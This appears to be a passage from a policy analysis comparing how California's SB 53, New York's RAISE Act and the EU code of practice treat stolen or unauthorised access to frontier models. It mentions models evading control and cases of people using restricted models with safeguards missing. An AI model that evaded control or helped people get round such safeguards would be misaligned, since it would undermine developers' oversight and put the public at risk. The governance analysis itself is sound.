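A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have evaded control, given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

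Suppose the intruder in the earlier example uses a stolen login to write attack code for a hospital's remote-access software, then runs the attack personally, and a patient dies. The developer would probably have nothing to report under SB 53, because the intruder did not reach the weights, one death is far below the threshold, and a human directed the attack. If an intruder instead used a helpful-only model to make a biological weapon that killed 60 people, the developer would have to report it.

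SB 53 gives the state one other way to learn about the risk. Large developers must send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They can submit these confidentially through Cal OES's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A developer that considers stolen access part of internal use would have to include any assessment it made of that risk. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the public can't check whether any developer has done so.

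The definition of an incident may not change soon. From January 2027, a state department must recommend updates to three definitions each year, but those definitions only determine which models and companies the law covers.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York nearly adopted a much broader rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to report "unauthorized use of a frontier model" as a safety incident within 72 hours if it provided clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This requirement would have applied even if the incident didn't involve model weights and nobody was hurt.

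That wording would have explicitly covered an outsider who used a helpful-only model through a researcher's account. The group that reached Mythos Preview reportedly built simple websites. The condition about increased risk would probably have excluded an intruder who did that, unless the access itself counted as evidence.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act largely adopts California's definitions, so it has much the same gap for stolen access. It keeps the 72-hour deadline, which is shorter than California's but helps only with incidents that meet the definition. The act takes effect in January 2027.

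In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed another variation in a framework for US legislation, which would require developers to report the unauthorised "exfiltration" or malicious modification of a model's weights. Unlike California's definition, Anthropic's doesn't require death or injury, so developers would have to report a theft of weights even if no one had misused them yet. But it leaves out unauthorised access, so it is even less likely to cover someone who only uses a model.

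### The EU's code of practice

The EU code is the clearest of these texts on stolen access. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to protect their most capable models against risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". The code lists theft separately, so unauthorised access must include something else, most naturally the use of a model by someone who shouldn't have it.

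The code also has measures for interface access to unreleased model parameters, and OpenAI's governance framework uses almost the same heading. Companies must decide which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders as well as outside groups. The code exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This fits the earlier finding that stolen access adds little when an open-weight model would do.

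METR (2025) wrote an example framework based on the code. It covers models that a company develops, sells or uses, and includes a section on reporting the risks of internal use. It is less clear how far the EU's rules apply to a model such as Anthropic's Model 2, which the company does not plan to sell anywhere.

Companies must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model to the EU's AI Office within five days. The code gives the exfiltration of weights as an example, but the duty can also cover other breaches, including ones that hurt nobody. A hijacked account that gave an intruder access to a helpful-only model for two weeks could reasonably count as serious. But a company could argue that the breach was minor if there was no known harm and no weights were taken, and the wording doesn't clearly rule that out.

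Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Act still requires Meta to provide adequate cybersecurity, but Meta has not committed to the code's more specific measures.

### Would developers have had to report the known cases?

On the known facts, none of the earlier cases would have been a critical safety incident under SB 53. Hacktron took over OpenAI employees' accounts and Cathedral entered Anthropic's business systems, but neither is known to have accessed model weights or injured anyone. Nor are the contractors who used Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers known to have done either. Anthropic told federal officials about Cathedral, but SB 53 did not require it to tell California.

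The Mythos case is the strongest candidate for reporting under the EU code, because people used a restricted model without permission and at least one safeguard was missing. Hacktron's access to OpenAI's internal code might also count as a serious breach, even though the researchers reported it themselves. Other laws could also require a company to disclose such a breach, for instance if the intruder saw customers' personal data.

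A duty to report every unauthorised use of a model would be impractical because criminals steal so many customers' access keys. Legislators could limit the duty to models that a developer withholds from the public or runs without its usual safeguards. That would cover a hijacked researcher's account and the Mythos case, but exclude nearly all of the trade in stolen customer accounts.
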